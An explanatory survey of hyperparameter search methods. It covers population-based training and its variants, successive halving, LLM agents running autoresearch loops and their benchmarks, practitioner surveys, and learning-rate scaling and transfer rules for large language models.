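Higher is better in every row. For the games, the baseline was random search with the same number of workers and training steps. For translation, it was a set of hyperparameters and a learning-rate schedule already heavily tuned by hand and with Bayesian optimization. For image generation, it was the best of several hand-designed schedules.

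The translation result may be the most impressive, though the gain was small. In the time of one training run, PBT beat settings that had taken many earlier runs to find. It also arrived at a learning-rate schedule very similar to the hand-tuned one, which starts low, jumps by a factor of about 1,000 and then decays.

Li and colleagues later compared PBT with ASHA. With 25 workers, ASHA did better on the easier CIFAR-10 search space, and the two performed about equally on the harder one. When they tuned a more modern LSTM with 16 chips, PBT led at first, but ASHA ended with a better model in every repetition. Unlike ASHA, PBT in its usual form can't tune the number or width of layers, because it can't copy weights between networks of different shapes.

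### Schedules, luck and feedback

PBT's lead over random search doesn't directly measure the value of feedback, because the two methods differ in other ways. PBT can use schedules, while random search in its simplest form tries only fixed settings. PBT also copies weights, so it can build on a training run that happened to go well.

Jaderberg and colleagues tried to separate these effects on DeepMind Lab. Copying weights without tuning the hyperparameters gave part of the improvement, and doing both worked best. They also trained with hyperparameters fixed from the start at the values PBT had reached by the end of training. This did worse than full PBT, which they interpreted as evidence that the schedule mattered.

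That last test probably overstates the value of schedules. PBT often lowers the learning rate during training, so the final value may be much too low for the start of a run. A fairer comparison would use the best fixed setting, or replay PBT's whole schedule in a new run. The replay would show whether the schedule works on its own or only in combination with the copying.

A search can use schedules without feedback during training. In the experiment with 500 workers, two of the nine hyperparameters controlled how fast the learning rate decayed and when the decay began. Random search can also sample such settings in a single round. PBT can discover irregular schedules that nobody would think to describe with two numbers, but the translation baseline suggests that a well-chosen simple schedule provides most of the benefit.

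In a toy problem from Jaderberg and colleagues, two workers try to bring two numbers from 0.9 down to zero, but one worker's settings change only the first number and the other's change only the second. Working alone, each reaches a score of about 0.4 out of a possible 1.2. When the weaker worker regularly copies the stronger one's progress and slightly changes its settings, they reach the optimum, and most of the improvement comes from the copying.

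Copying weights also lets PBT benefit from lucky runs. Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, measured this by giving 32 simulated robots identical, fixed hyperparameters, so that PBT could only replace the weights of poor performers with those of good ones. This beat 32 independent runs on two tasks, a running cheetah and a two-legged walker. When PBT was also allowed to tune the hyperparameters, its performance on both tasks dropped. All of PBT's benefit on these tasks therefore came from selecting lucky runs.

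Luck matters especially in reinforcement learning, where two runs with the same settings can end very differently. The gain is real for someone who needs one good model, but less useful to someone who wants hyperparameters that will work again. PBT produces a trained model and a record of how it was trained, with no assurance that a new run would turn out as well.

### Greedy selection

Population-based training favors whatever improves the score before the next check, and Jaderberg and colleagues described it as greedy. They found that populations of ten or fewer models gave more variable and sometimes poorer results, and that 20 to 40 models were enough for consistent gains.

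Parker-Holder, Nguyen and Roberts (2020) argued in *Provably Efficient Online Hyperparameter Optimization with Population-Based Bandits* that PBT neglects "late bloomers", configurations that need time before they do well. Their alternative, PB2, still copies weights but chooses the new hyperparameters with a Gaussian process, which predicts how much a configuration will improve the score before the next check. The model discounts old results because the best settings change during training. As in the batch methods, each choice accounts for the configurations that other workers are about to try.

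They tested it with only four models per population. These are the rewards on three simulated control tasks:

| Task | Random search | Bayesian optimization | ASHA | PBT | PB2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bipedal walker | 234 | 133 | 236 | 223 | 276 |
| Lunar lander | 161 | 206 | 213 | 159 | 235 |
| Hopper | 1,638 | 1,760 | 1,819 | 1,492 | 2,346 |

PBT did worse than random search on all three. PB2 did best, so a good model of past results made up for the small population.

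A better model doesn't solve the problem of greed, however. Doulazmi and colleagues ran much longer experiments with 32 models, in which PBT could copy and change hyperparameters every million steps. They compared it with random search and with their own method, MF-PBT:

| Task | Random search, 50 million steps | PBT, 50 million steps | Random search, 1 billion steps | PBT, 1 billion steps | MF-PBT, 1 billion steps |
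|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 9,021 | 8,348 | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,437 | 2,542 | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 6,858 | 6,820 | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| Cheetah | 4,906 | 4,914 | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
| Walker | 3,309 | 3,822 | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

After 50 million steps, PBT was ahead of random search or close to it on most tasks, but after a billion it was clearly behind on four of the five. On the walker task, it barely improved over the last 950 million steps. PB2 also fell behind random search in the long run, so PBT's crude way of changing hyperparameters was not the main cause.

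Doulazmi and colleagues describe two ways in which frequent selection goes wrong. Lowering the learning rate often improves the score at once, because the model settles into the solution it has already found. PBT therefore keeps choosing lower learning rates until the models can no longer find anything better. Repeated copying also makes the models more alike, so they can all get stuck on the same solution, such as making a humanoid run on one leg.

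Feedback helped PBT, but too many rounds of it made the results worse. Most versions that acted only every 10, 25 or 50 million steps beat random search. The best interval was 50 million steps for the humanoid and 25 million for the cheetah, or 20 and 40 rounds per billion steps instead of 1,000.

MF-PBT divides the 32 models into four groups of eight and gives each group a different interval, of 1, 10, 25 or 50 million steps. If a model in a slow group outperforms one in a fast group, the fast group can copy both its weights and its hyperparameters. Slow groups can copy only weights from fast groups, so they can't pick up a learning rate that has fallen too low. MF-PBT beat both PBT and random search on all five tasks at both lengths.

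Splitting a population four ways isn't practical for someone who can train only a few models. Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2025), in *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts*, worked with budgets of just eight full training runs. Their program starts with short intervals and restarts with a longer one when the best score improves more slowly. At each restart, half of the models keep the earlier weights, shrunk and with noise added, and the rest start afresh. The restarts share the original budget, so they add no training steps.

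On eight image and robotics tasks, this method on average matched or beat five earlier versions of PBT, as well as random search, ASHA and a version of SMAC with early stopping. Chebykin and colleagues had earlier found that no version of PBT consistently beat the others and that results depended heavily on the interval between updates. Published gains for any one version may therefore partly reflect a well-chosen interval.

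### When early scores mislead

These methods work only if early scores predict final ones well enough. Suppose that, in the small language model, a learning rate of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.1 after a ninth of the training and 3.4 at the end, while a learning rate of 0.001 gives 3.9 and then 3.6. The rate of 0.01 is better in the end, but successive halving would discard it at the first cut, and PBT would overwrite it with a copy of the worse configuration.

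The early ranking can be imprecise, because successive halving with a factor of 3 keeps the best configuration as long as it ranks in the top third at each cut. Errors in ordering the poor configurations don't affect the final choice. Aggressive early stopping worked well in most of the ASHA and Hyperband experiments, which suggests that their early rankings were accurate enough.

Noise can also make early scores useless. Falkner and colleagues tested BOHB on an artificial problem in which a cheap evaluation was a noisier version of a full one. BOHB did best with 16 hyperparameters, but with 64 it began to lose to Bayesian methods that used only full evaluations. *On Hyperparameter Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2020) warns that BOHB can be slower than standard Bayesian optimization when small budgets aren't representative of full ones.

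Hyperband and BOHB limit the harm from misleading early scores by training some random configurations to completion regardless of those scores. If early scores don't predict final results at all, BOHB is slower than random search by at most a factor equal to the number of brackets divided by the share of configurations it draws at random. With five brackets and a third of configurations drawn at random, that factor is 15. PBT lacks this protection because it replaces a slow starter's weights as soon as another model is far enough ahead.

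A researcher can check whether early rankings predict final ones by training a few dozen random configurations to the end and comparing the two. This takes one full round, and the result may not hold for longer runs. In the robot experiments, PBT looked as good as or better than random search on most tasks at 50 million steps, and its failure became clear only much later.

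## AI agents that run the search

Bayesian optimization and successive halving use only configurations and scores. An AI agent based on a large language model can also read the training code and error messages. It starts with some knowledge of which settings usually work, which the other methods have to get from trials. It can also change things that nobody listed as hyperparameters.

### The autoresearch loop

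The best-known example is autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in early 2026. SkyPilot, which makes a tool for running jobs on cloud computers, describes the loop:

1. An agent reads the training script of a small language model and edits it.
2. The script trains the model for five minutes on one GPU.
3. A program that the agent can't edit measures the model's loss on text it hasn't seen.
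4. The agent keeps the edit if the loss improved and drops it otherwise, then returns to step 1.

The loss is measured in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of the text using the model's predictions, so lower is better. The agent may change anything in the script, including the architecture. Larger models get fewer training steps in five minutes, so the search finds whatever works best in that time on that chip.

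Karpathy let an agent run for two days. According to Fortune (2026), the agent carried out 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which together cut the training time of a somewhat larger model by about 11%.

The loop runs its 700 experiments one at a time, but all the experiments between two kept edits start from the same script. If the agent kept only those 20 edits, it could have run the same experiments in about 20 parallel rounds, averaging 35 experiments each. That assumes the agent would have thought of the same edits without seeing the failures in between, which nobody has tested.

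### Agents against classical methods

Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, 2026) tested nine search methods on Karpathy's task, each with 24 hours of training time on one GPU. They repeated each search three times. A program extracted 14 hyperparameters from the script, and the researchers chose a range for each. Some agents could set only these 14 values, while others could edit the whole script. Every method started from Karpathy's default settings, which give a loss of about 0.991.

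| Method | Can change | Final loss | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 14 hyperparameters | 0.9873 | 56% |
| SMAC | 14 hyperparameters | 0.9778 | 36% |
| TPE | 14 hyperparameters | 0.9768 | 11% |
| CMA-ES | 14 hyperparameters | 0.9785 | 16% |
| Agent with Qwen 27B | 14 hyperparameters | 0.9904 | 1% |
| Agent with Qwen 27B | Whole script | 0.9814 | 12% |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | Whole script | 0.9770 | 5% |
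| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 hyperparameters | 0.9739 | 17% |

TPE improved on the default almost four times as much as random search did. The agent using the open model Qwen 27B hardly improved on the default when it could set only the 14 hyperparameters. It made very small changes, and the average distance between consecutive trials was about a seventh of TPE's. When Claude Opus 4.6 edited the whole script, its result differed from TPE's by no more than a tenth of the variation between repetitions.

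Centaur, the researchers' own method, combines an agent with CMA-ES, which draws configurations from a bell-shaped distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution toward the ones that scored well. On 30% of trials, Centaur gives a language model this distribution, the five best configurations and the last 20 trials, and lets it replace the configuration that CMA-ES proposed, which it almost always does. In one case, the language model changed a batch size of 61 to 64, which suits the hardware better, and chose an attention pattern that saves memory. CMA-ES could find these improvements only by trial and error.

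Centaur worked almost as well with a Qwen model of only 0.8 billion parameters, with a loss of 0.9766. But when Qwen 27B chose 80% of the trials instead of 30%, the loss rose to 0.9902, much worse than CMA-ES alone. These smaller models could make useful suggestions but were bad at keeping track of a long search.

### Running out of memory

A configuration with a large network or batch can need more memory than the GPU has, which crashes the trial. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that avoiding these crashes matters more than trying varied configurations. They point out that two other methods based on language models crashed about as often as random search, even though the models had access to every earlier failure.

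However, the crashes wasted little time, because a failed trial ends in under 30 seconds while a successful one takes five minutes. Random search still completed about 250 trials in 24 hours, compared with about 280 for TPE. SMAC crashed three times as often as TPE and ended only 0.001 behind it, and the agent that almost never crashed had the worst result in the table. A high crash rate seems mostly a symptom of a search that hasn't found where the good configurations are.

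A non-adaptive search could also avoid most crashes by first running every configuration for 30 seconds and replacing the ones that fail. That would remove one reason random search does worse than TPE, but it wouldn't make them equally good.

### Newer models

In May 2026, Ferreira and colleagues updated these results with more repetitions and newer models. With eight repetitions, TPE's average improved to 0.9755, and the better agents roughly matched it. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 0.9752 by setting only the 14 hyperparameters, and Opus 4.6 reached 0.9753 by editing the script. Centaur with Opus 4.6 still led at 0.9738, but it did worse than TPE when it used Opus 4.7 (0.9764) or Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.9780). Some of these differences are probably luck, since each average comes from only five to eight repetitions.

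*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) found that later models are much better at choosing experiments on eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data and fine-tuning a model. The model under test designs the experiments and interprets the results. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code, so programming skill has little effect on the comparison. Each attempt gets one GPU, 40 hours of computing and 120 hours of elapsed time. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, and used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline.

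The compute multiplier is the computing time a human expert needed to reach a given score divided by the time the model needed. It resembles the efficiency factor from the benchmarks, except that the baseline is the expert instead of random search. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, so it would match an expert's 40-hour result in about 17 hours. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because the results vary so much between tasks.

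The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. On four of the tasks, Opus 4.5 had a multiplier of 0.14 and Opus 5.0 had 1.12. The models that Ferreira and colleagues tested came between these two, so their results probably understate what current agents can do.

The final scores relative to the expert's improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months. As with the efficiency factors, a model can reach the expert's score in half the time and still finish only slightly ahead.

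Agents also differ from human experts in how they use a round. Fable 5.1, another recent Claude model, tends to put several training runs into one experiment, while the experts usually changed one thing at a time. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run with a new seed, so it was more likely to build on a lucky result.

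Reasoning can replace some experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, and estimate that this made it 1.38 times as efficient. The confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the true effect could be zero. They also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from earlier results in the same search. The best models' error was about halfway between the error from repeating the last score and the lowest error that random variation allows. A researcher who can predict a result doesn't have to wait for it, so better predictions would reduce the number of rounds as well as the compute.

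Each attempt in TasteVal runs one experiment at a time, so a multiplier of 2 means taking half the time on the same hardware. TasteVal doesn't measure the effect of adding GPUs. Jaffe and Sherburn warn that serial and parallel compute aren't interchangeable, because a longer run allows more rounds of learning, while a larger cluster only allows more experiments per round. They think the multiplier for parallel compute is probably growing faster, but they have no data on it.

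### Ten thousand experiments

*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Xiaoyi Li, 2026) describes a much larger search. Two agents, one using Claude Opus and the other Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 10,469 experiments in 27 days on up to 16 GPUs. They searched for the best way to detect collisions in dashcam videos, choosing a backbone (a pretrained network that converts video frames into numbers), an encoder that combines the frames over time, and the training settings. Li ran the search with Orze, which Li also develops.

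The combination of backbone and encoder explained 94% of the variation in scores, and the other hyperparameters 6%. But the agents had run far more experiments on some combinations than on others. When Li counted only ten experiments from each combination, the share explained by backbone and encoder fell to 50%. The backbone mattered most, since the encoder explained only 3.5% of the variation among experiments with the best backbone, V-JEPA 2.

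A search that depends mainly on one choice among six backbones suits a single round of experiments. There are only 30 combinations of backbone and encoder, so at three to ten minutes per experiment, 16 GPUs could try each once within an hour. The agents spent the first ten days on backbones designed for still images before one agent proposed V-JEPA 2, which is designed for video. Much of that delay came from not having V-JEPA 2 on the list of candidates.

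Li also compared the agents with random search. After 50 trials, the agents' best model had an average precision (maximum 1) of 0.985, compared with 0.965 for random search. The comparison heavily favored the agents, because Li started counting their trials only after the last of several bug fixes, when they had already completed more than 7,000 experiments and settled on the V-JEPA 2 backbone. Random search used that backbone in at most about a fifth of its trials. A fairer test would start both from nothing or give random search the same backbone. The scores are also hard to reconcile with the 0.9245 that Li reports for the best configuration of the whole search.

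Taken in random order, the 3,003 experiments run after the last bug fix reach 0.988 after 50 trials, slightly better than in the order the agents ran them. The best configurations therefore tended to come late, as they would if the agents were still learning.

The bugs had a larger effect. Three of them silently changed the settings of about 8,975 experiments, for example by ignoring the agents' choice of loss function. The agents kept running experiments until people found the errors. Li attributes most of the improvement over the whole search to the bug fixes.

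### Withholding the results

Hiding an agent's results from it is a direct way to measure how much it gains from feedback. *AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) did this on 30 tasks from published machine-learning projects. Each search starts with one run at the default settings, followed by five more trials, each with about a tenth of the project's normal training. A score of 0 means no improvement on the default, and 1 means matching the project's published result.

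| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| TPE | −0.113 |
| Random search | −0.034 |
| BOHB variant | 0.018 |
| Qwen3-32B, results hidden | 0.052 |
| Qwen3-32B, results visible | 0.148 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.305 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.407 |

Qwen3-32B lost about two-thirds of its score when it couldn't see the results of its five trials. It still beat all three classical methods, because it had the task description and some prior knowledge of sensible settings. These raised its score 0.086 above that of random search, and seeing the results added a similar amount, 0.096. Five trials were too few for TPE to learn much.

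This test probably overstates the value of feedback because it scores the last trial instead of the best one, so random search is scored only on its fifth draw. Scoring the best trial, as is usual, would help the methods without feedback the most. Huai and colleagues didn't repeat the experiment with a stronger model. A better agent might gain more from each result, or it might need the results less because its first guesses are better.

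### Sixteen GPUs at once

SkyPilot gave an autoresearch agent 16 GPUs instead of one. Over eight hours, the agent submitted about 910 experiments, of which about 700 produced valid results, and lowered the loss from 1.003 to 0.974. It usually ran 10 to 13 experiments at a time, often as grids. SkyPilot says a "simulated sequential baseline" would have needed 72 hours, nine times as long, to reach the same loss.

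SkyPilot doesn't explain how it simulated the baseline. One GPU runs about 10 experiments an hour and the 16 GPUs ran about 90, a ratio that matches the ninefold speedup. In 72 hours, one GPU would run 720 experiments, almost exactly the number of valid results in the parallel run. The baseline therefore seems to be the same experiments run one after another. If so, the speedup measures only how many more experiments the agent could run in the same time. A real sequential agent would have seen every result before choosing its next experiment, and might have needed fewer experiments.

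In *AutoScientists* (2026), a single autoresearch agent took 65 experiments to reach a loss of 0.978, which would take about six and a half hours at SkyPilot's one-GPU rate. SkyPilot's agent was at 0.981 after about 200 experiments and at 0.977 after about 420, which took between two and five hours. On these figures, 16 GPUs were only about 1.5 to 3 times as fast as one and used three to six times as many experiments. This estimate is rough because it compares individual runs that started from slightly different losses.

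The advantage may have been larger later in the search. In *AutoScientists*, a single agent that started from 0.9777 found no improvement in 100 experiments, while SkyPilot's agent got down to 0.974.

SkyPilot also argues that parallel search found things a sequential agent would miss. Its agent tried six model widths at once, saw the trend and picked the best. A sequential agent might have tried one slightly wider model, seen no gain and moved on. That's plausible, but SkyPilot didn't test it by running a sequential agent.

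The run was not a single round, however. At about six minutes per experiment, eight hours leaves time for up to 80 rounds. SkyPilot divides them into five phases. The last column is inferred from its account of each phase:

| Phase | Experiments | Loss at the end | Did it need earlier results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Batch size, optimizer settings, depth and others | 1–200 | 0.981 | No |
| 2. Width of the model | 200–420 | 0.977 | Perhaps |
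| 3. Retuning the wider model | 420–560 | 0.975 | Yes |
| 4. Optimizer settings again | 560–700 | 0.974 | Perhaps |
| 5. Combinations of the best settings | 700–910 | About 0.974 | Yes |

The agent could have tested width in the first hour, but the wider model might have looked worse with the original batch size. Wider models get fewer training steps in five minutes, and the smaller batches from phase 1 allowed more steps. Phase 3 tuned the wider model, so it had to wait for phase 2 to determine the width. In phase 4, the main gain came from trying five values of one optimizer setting at once. The agent could have done that at the start, though the best value might then have been different.

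So the phases contain a chain of perhaps three or four dependent steps, each of which took many rounds in practice. Roughly three-quarters of the total improvement came in phase 1, which did not depend on an earlier phase but still took about 15 to 20 rounds.

The gains in the later phases are less certain because the GPUs weren't identical. Thirteen were H100s and three were faster H200s, and the same configuration scored about 0.005 better on an H200, which is more than the total improvement after phase 2. The agent noticed the difference on its own and began to screen ideas on the H100s before retesting the best on the H200s, much as successive halving gives promising configurations a longer trial. Some configurations ranked differently on the two chips.

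### Several short runs or one long one

Another way to use parallel hardware is to run several agents. Independent agents often settle on different approaches early and then spend most of their time refining them. *Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on 13 research and engineering tasks, with the same total model usage for each method. One long run had an average score of 0.47, and the best of four runs, each a quarter as long, averaged 0.54. The paper's own method averaged 0.78. At three points, it starts four parallel agents and then continues with the best one. The second and third groups start from copies of the leader's files but without its conversation history. If the four agents run at the same time, the longest sequence of work is a little under half as long as the single run. A few well-timed rounds of parallel work therefore did better than a fully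 serial or fully parallel search.

More elaborate use of feedback doesn't always help. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) gave six kinds of research agent the same language model and 100 steps on each of 18 tasks. The simple autoresearch loop had an average improvement of 0.192, compared with 0.193 for the best agent, which explores a tree of possible edits and can return to earlier ones. One of the two worst agents writes all its ideas at the start and pursues each without learning from the others, so its poor result fits the idea that feedback matters. But the other was a tree search, like the best agent. The simple loop did best on tasks where small edits often helped, and broader searches did better where improvements were rare. An agent that began with the simple loop and branched out only when it got stuck beat all six.

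## How practitioners tune models

The methods researchers use to tune their own models are also evidence, though weak, of the value of adaptive search. If search programs that learn from each result saved most teams a lot of time or money, most teams should be using them. But people also choose a method because they know it, because their lab has already installed it or because others can reproduce the results.

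### What researchers report

Bouthillier and Varoquaux (2020), in *Survey of machine-learning experimental methods at NeurIPS2019 and ICLR2020*, asked authors at two leading machine-learning conferences how they ran their experiments. Respondents had tuned hyperparameters for 80% of the NeurIPS papers and 88% of the ICLR papers. Only 7% and 6% of the papers, respectively, used a method other than manual tuning, grid search or random search. *Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning* cites these figures and says the organizers of the Black-Box Optimization Challenge proposed the contest to show that better methods exist.

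According to Varoquaux's online summary of the same title, almost half of those who tuned did so by hand, and most of the rest used grid search. Manual tuning is also adaptive, so many researchers used feedback even though few used adaptive programs.

The searches were also small, typically with three to five hyperparameters and fewer than 50 training runs. With four hyperparameters, a full grid of that size can test only two values of each, because three would take 81 runs. In Kégl's comparison, which had similar budgets, the best programs were two to three times as fast as random search. That speedup may not justify the effort of learning a new tool for one paper. Varoquaux attributes the simple methods and small searches mostly to the cost of training. The response rates were 35.6% for NeurIPS and 48.6% for ICLR, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

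In a newer study, *Practitioner Motives to Use Different Hyperparameter Optimization Methods*, Kannengießer, Hasebrook and colleagues (2025) asked practitioners why they chose their tuning methods, interviewing 20 and then surveying 49 others. Manual tuning was again the most common method, followed by grid search, Bayesian optimization and random search. Bayesian optimization may have become more popular since 2020, but the two surveys aren't comparable because the older one counted methods used in particular papers, while the newer one counted methods people had used in any past project. Of the 166 people who started the newer questionnaire, 117 didn't finish it.

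Many of practitioners' reasons for choosing a tuning method had little to do with how quickly it finds good configurations. Two academics used grid search to avoid having to explain Bayesian optimization in their papers to readers who didn't know it. Another tuned by hand to avoid arguing with colleagues over shared computers. Someone in industry would have turned down even an excellent Bayesian program if it lacked an online dashboard for managing the machines. Others tuned by hand because they wanted to understand the model, a goal that 67% of the survey respondents shared.

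The respondents rated ease of use and the size of the search space as the biggest influences on their choice. The ability to run trials in parallel was among the factors they considered least often. Their choices are therefore weak evidence about the value of a round of feedback.

### Google's advice: adapt between searches

Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, the main chapter of its Deep Learning Tuning Playbook, is more informative because it explains its recommendations. Google assumes that the reader can run at least several trials in parallel, and recommends repeating four steps:

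1. Pick a narrow goal, such as finding out whether more layers would help.
2. Design and run a study, which is a set of trials drawn from one search space.
3. Examine the results, including whether the search ranges were wide enough.
4. Decide whether to adopt the change.

A researcher comparing networks with different numbers of layers has to tune the learning rate separately for each number, because the best rate depends on the architecture. Otherwise a deeper network might perform worse only because its learning rate was wrong. The researcher can keep the same activation function (the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input) throughout if earlier studies showed that the best choice doesn't depend on depth, so the results of one study determine what the next one doesn't need to tune.

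Within each study, Google prefers quasi-random search, mostly because of what people can learn from the trials. A researcher who later decides to judge models by a different measure can rank the same trials again, whereas an adaptive search would have concentrated on configurations that did well on the original measure. Quasi-random studies are also easy to reproduce, even after the software has changed. Finally, a best trial at the edge of the search space is a more reliable sign that the range is too narrow than it would be in an adaptive search, which may have sampled the middle too little after a few unlucky early trials.

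Covering the search space evenly also lets one study answer several questions. Suppose 100 trials vary the learning rate and weight decay. The researcher can divide them into five bands by learning rate, with about 20 trials in each, and compare the best trial from each band. The researcher can then regroup the same 100 trials by weight decay and make the same comparison. If an adaptive program had put 80 trials in one band, the other four would average only five each, too few for a fair comparison.

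Google is more tentative about speed. In its experience, adaptive algorithms rarely beat a quasi-random search with twice the budget, especially when many trials run in parallel. This claim isn't fully independent of the evidence from the 117 datasets, because Google credits Jamieson and a colleague with pointing out how well random search does with double the budget. Google also accepts that the best Bayesian programs can do much better on some problems.

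Google recommends Bayesian optimization once exploration is over. By then the researcher knows which hyperparameters matter and has a search space that comfortably surrounds the best trial. The only remaining aim is finding the best configuration, so the trials no longer need to be easy to interpret. Google also finds Bayesian optimization much more attractive for people who can run only a few trials at once but have time for many in sequence.

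This advice moves most of the adaptation from within a search to between searches. A team that runs ten studies of 50 trials each, with 50 workers, waits for results ten times, while a program running 500 trials one at a time waits 500 times. But the team's ten decisions can change much more than the program's 500, because people can widen a range, replace the optimizer or fix a bug. The autoresearch agents already make some of these decisions, though Google considers fully automatic search of the whole space impractical because no algorithm can yet do it efficiently. So Google prefers non-adaptive search within each study, but its method still depends on running many studies one after another.

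### Large language models: search small, then scale up

The largest language models take too much compute to train for anyone to run even one such study at full size. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters the model uses per token (a word fragment) multiplied by the number of tokens in its training data. Kimi K2, a large Chinese model, uses 32.6 billion parameters per token and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. By this rule, its training took about 5,000 times as much compute as training a one-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. A team could run 120 trials of the smaller model with about 2.4% of the compute used to train Kimi K2.

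In April 2026, Jamieson and Talwalkar described current practice as Jamieson had heard it. Developers train several small models on modest amounts of data, enlarge the best ones and train them on more data, then repeat this with the best of those. The procedure resembles successive halving, except that the models grow between stages. Jamieson claims no credit for it, and says that deciding how to divide compute among candidates now matters more than choosing hyperparameters cleverly. The account is secondhand and very brief, but published technical reports also describe tuning on small models.

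*How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (January 2026) distinguishes two ways of using small models to choose hyperparameters for a large one, fitting and transfer. In fitting, researchers find the best hyperparameters at several small sizes and extend the trend to the large size. In transfer, they tune one small model and use a rule to convert its settings to the large model.

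### Fitting a trend

The largest published sweep of this kind is probably the one behind the Step Law. In *Predictable Scale*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained 3,700 language models on about 100 trillion tokens, using nearly a million Nvidia H800 chip-hours. A cluster of 10,000 such chips could provide that much computing time in about four days.

They ran grids of learning rates and batch sizes for models with between 60 million and one billion parameters. For a model with N parameters (not counting those that represent the vocabulary) and D training tokens, they arrived at these formulas:

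best learning rate ≈ 1.79 × N^(−0.713) × D^0.307

best batch size in tokens ≈ 0.58 × D^0.571

For a model with one billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, the formulas give a learning rate of 0.0016 and a batch size of 1.1 million tokens. Li, Zheng and colleagues left this case out when fitting the formulas so that they could use it as a test. They trained 120 models at this size and token count with different settings, and the loss at the predicted settings was within 0.09% of the lowest they found. Settings from several older formulas gave losses 0.4% to 1% above the lowest.

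But other teams have not found the same trend. Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, ran similar grids with a different dataset, architecture and learning-rate schedule. For the same one-billion-parameter example, their formula gives a learning rate of about 0.0006, a little over a third of the Step Law's value. The formula worked well on their own models. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model they had left out of the fit, its predicted learning rates were off by an average of 28% and its batch sizes by 10%, after they smoothed out the noise in the test results.

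Reports on larger models show similar disagreements. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a formula based on six learning rates at each of four model sizes, from 2 to 16 billion parameters. The formula gives a learning rate of about 0.00035 for Kimi K2, whose developers used 0.0002, and nobody knows which would have been better. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) compares the Laguna formula with one fitted to models of about 5 and 10 billion parameters. The new formula gives 0.00051 where Laguna's gives about 0.00032, after a rough correction for their different schedules. The result also depended strongly on the text used to measure the loss.

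It is therefore safer for a team to reuse a tuning method than the hyperparameter values it produced. After a major change to the data, architecture or optimizer, the team may need to run new grids, which adds a round of small trials before the next large run.

### Transferring settings

Transfer relies on theory to predict how the best settings change with size. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues, 2025) extends µP, the best-known set of transfer rules. µP is based on the idea that as a network gets wider, its training behavior can approach a fixed limit if the learning rates and starting weights are scaled correctly with width. Two networks close to the same limit should then have the same best settings, after the known conversion for width.

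For most of a network's weights, the rule is to divide the learning rate by the factor by which the width grows. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also multiply it by the square root of the growth in batch size, and divide it by the square root of the growth in training tokens. Suppose that 0.008 is best for a small model, and that the large model is 8 times as wide, with 4 times the batch size and 16 times the training data. The converted learning rate is

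0.008 × 1/8 × √(4/16) = 0.0005

The researchers gave each of 13 types of network part its own learning rate, weight decay and other settings, so the search space had far more dimensions than usual. Random search did badly because, unless they carefully adjusted the ranges by hand, either every run became unstable or the ranges left out the best configuration. Standard Bayesian optimization often failed too, so they used a local search, which tries random changes near good configurations it has already found.

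This search needed feedback, but it could get that using little compute, from a model with only 50 million parameters. At that size, a model with the best shared settings had to train 2.3 times as long to match one with separate settings. The researchers then used the separate settings, without further tuning, in a run with about 600 times the compute, where they still gave a 1.32-fold speedup. The benefit was smaller there, perhaps because the conversion rules are imperfect or because separate settings matter less in large models.

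Short runs can also be a poor guide to long ones. In another experiment, Mlodozeniec and colleagues compared 4,842 learning-rate schedules over five training lengths. The best schedule for a short run was never the opening part of the best schedule for a longer run. A team that picked the best schedule for the first stage and then extended it would make the same greedy mistake as population-based training.

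### The rounds that remain

Tuning on small models can reduce the number of full-size rounds to one, but the stages before it still form a chain. Here is an invented example in the style of Jamieson's account, with the compute measured in full-size runs:

| Stage | Candidates | Compute for each | Total compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 0.001 | 0.064 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
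| Final run | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first three stages together use 0.62 of the compute of a full run. The team could avoid waiting between them by training all 64 candidates at all three small sizes at once, but that would take 7.1 full runs of compute, 11 times as much. If the length of a run is proportional to its compute, the three stages take only 11% longer in sequence than all at once, because the third takes most of the time. Using the results at each small size to choose candidates for the next is therefore worth the small delay in this example, provided that the ranking at one size mostly holds at the next. The first stage would eliminate a candidate that outperforms the others only in large models.

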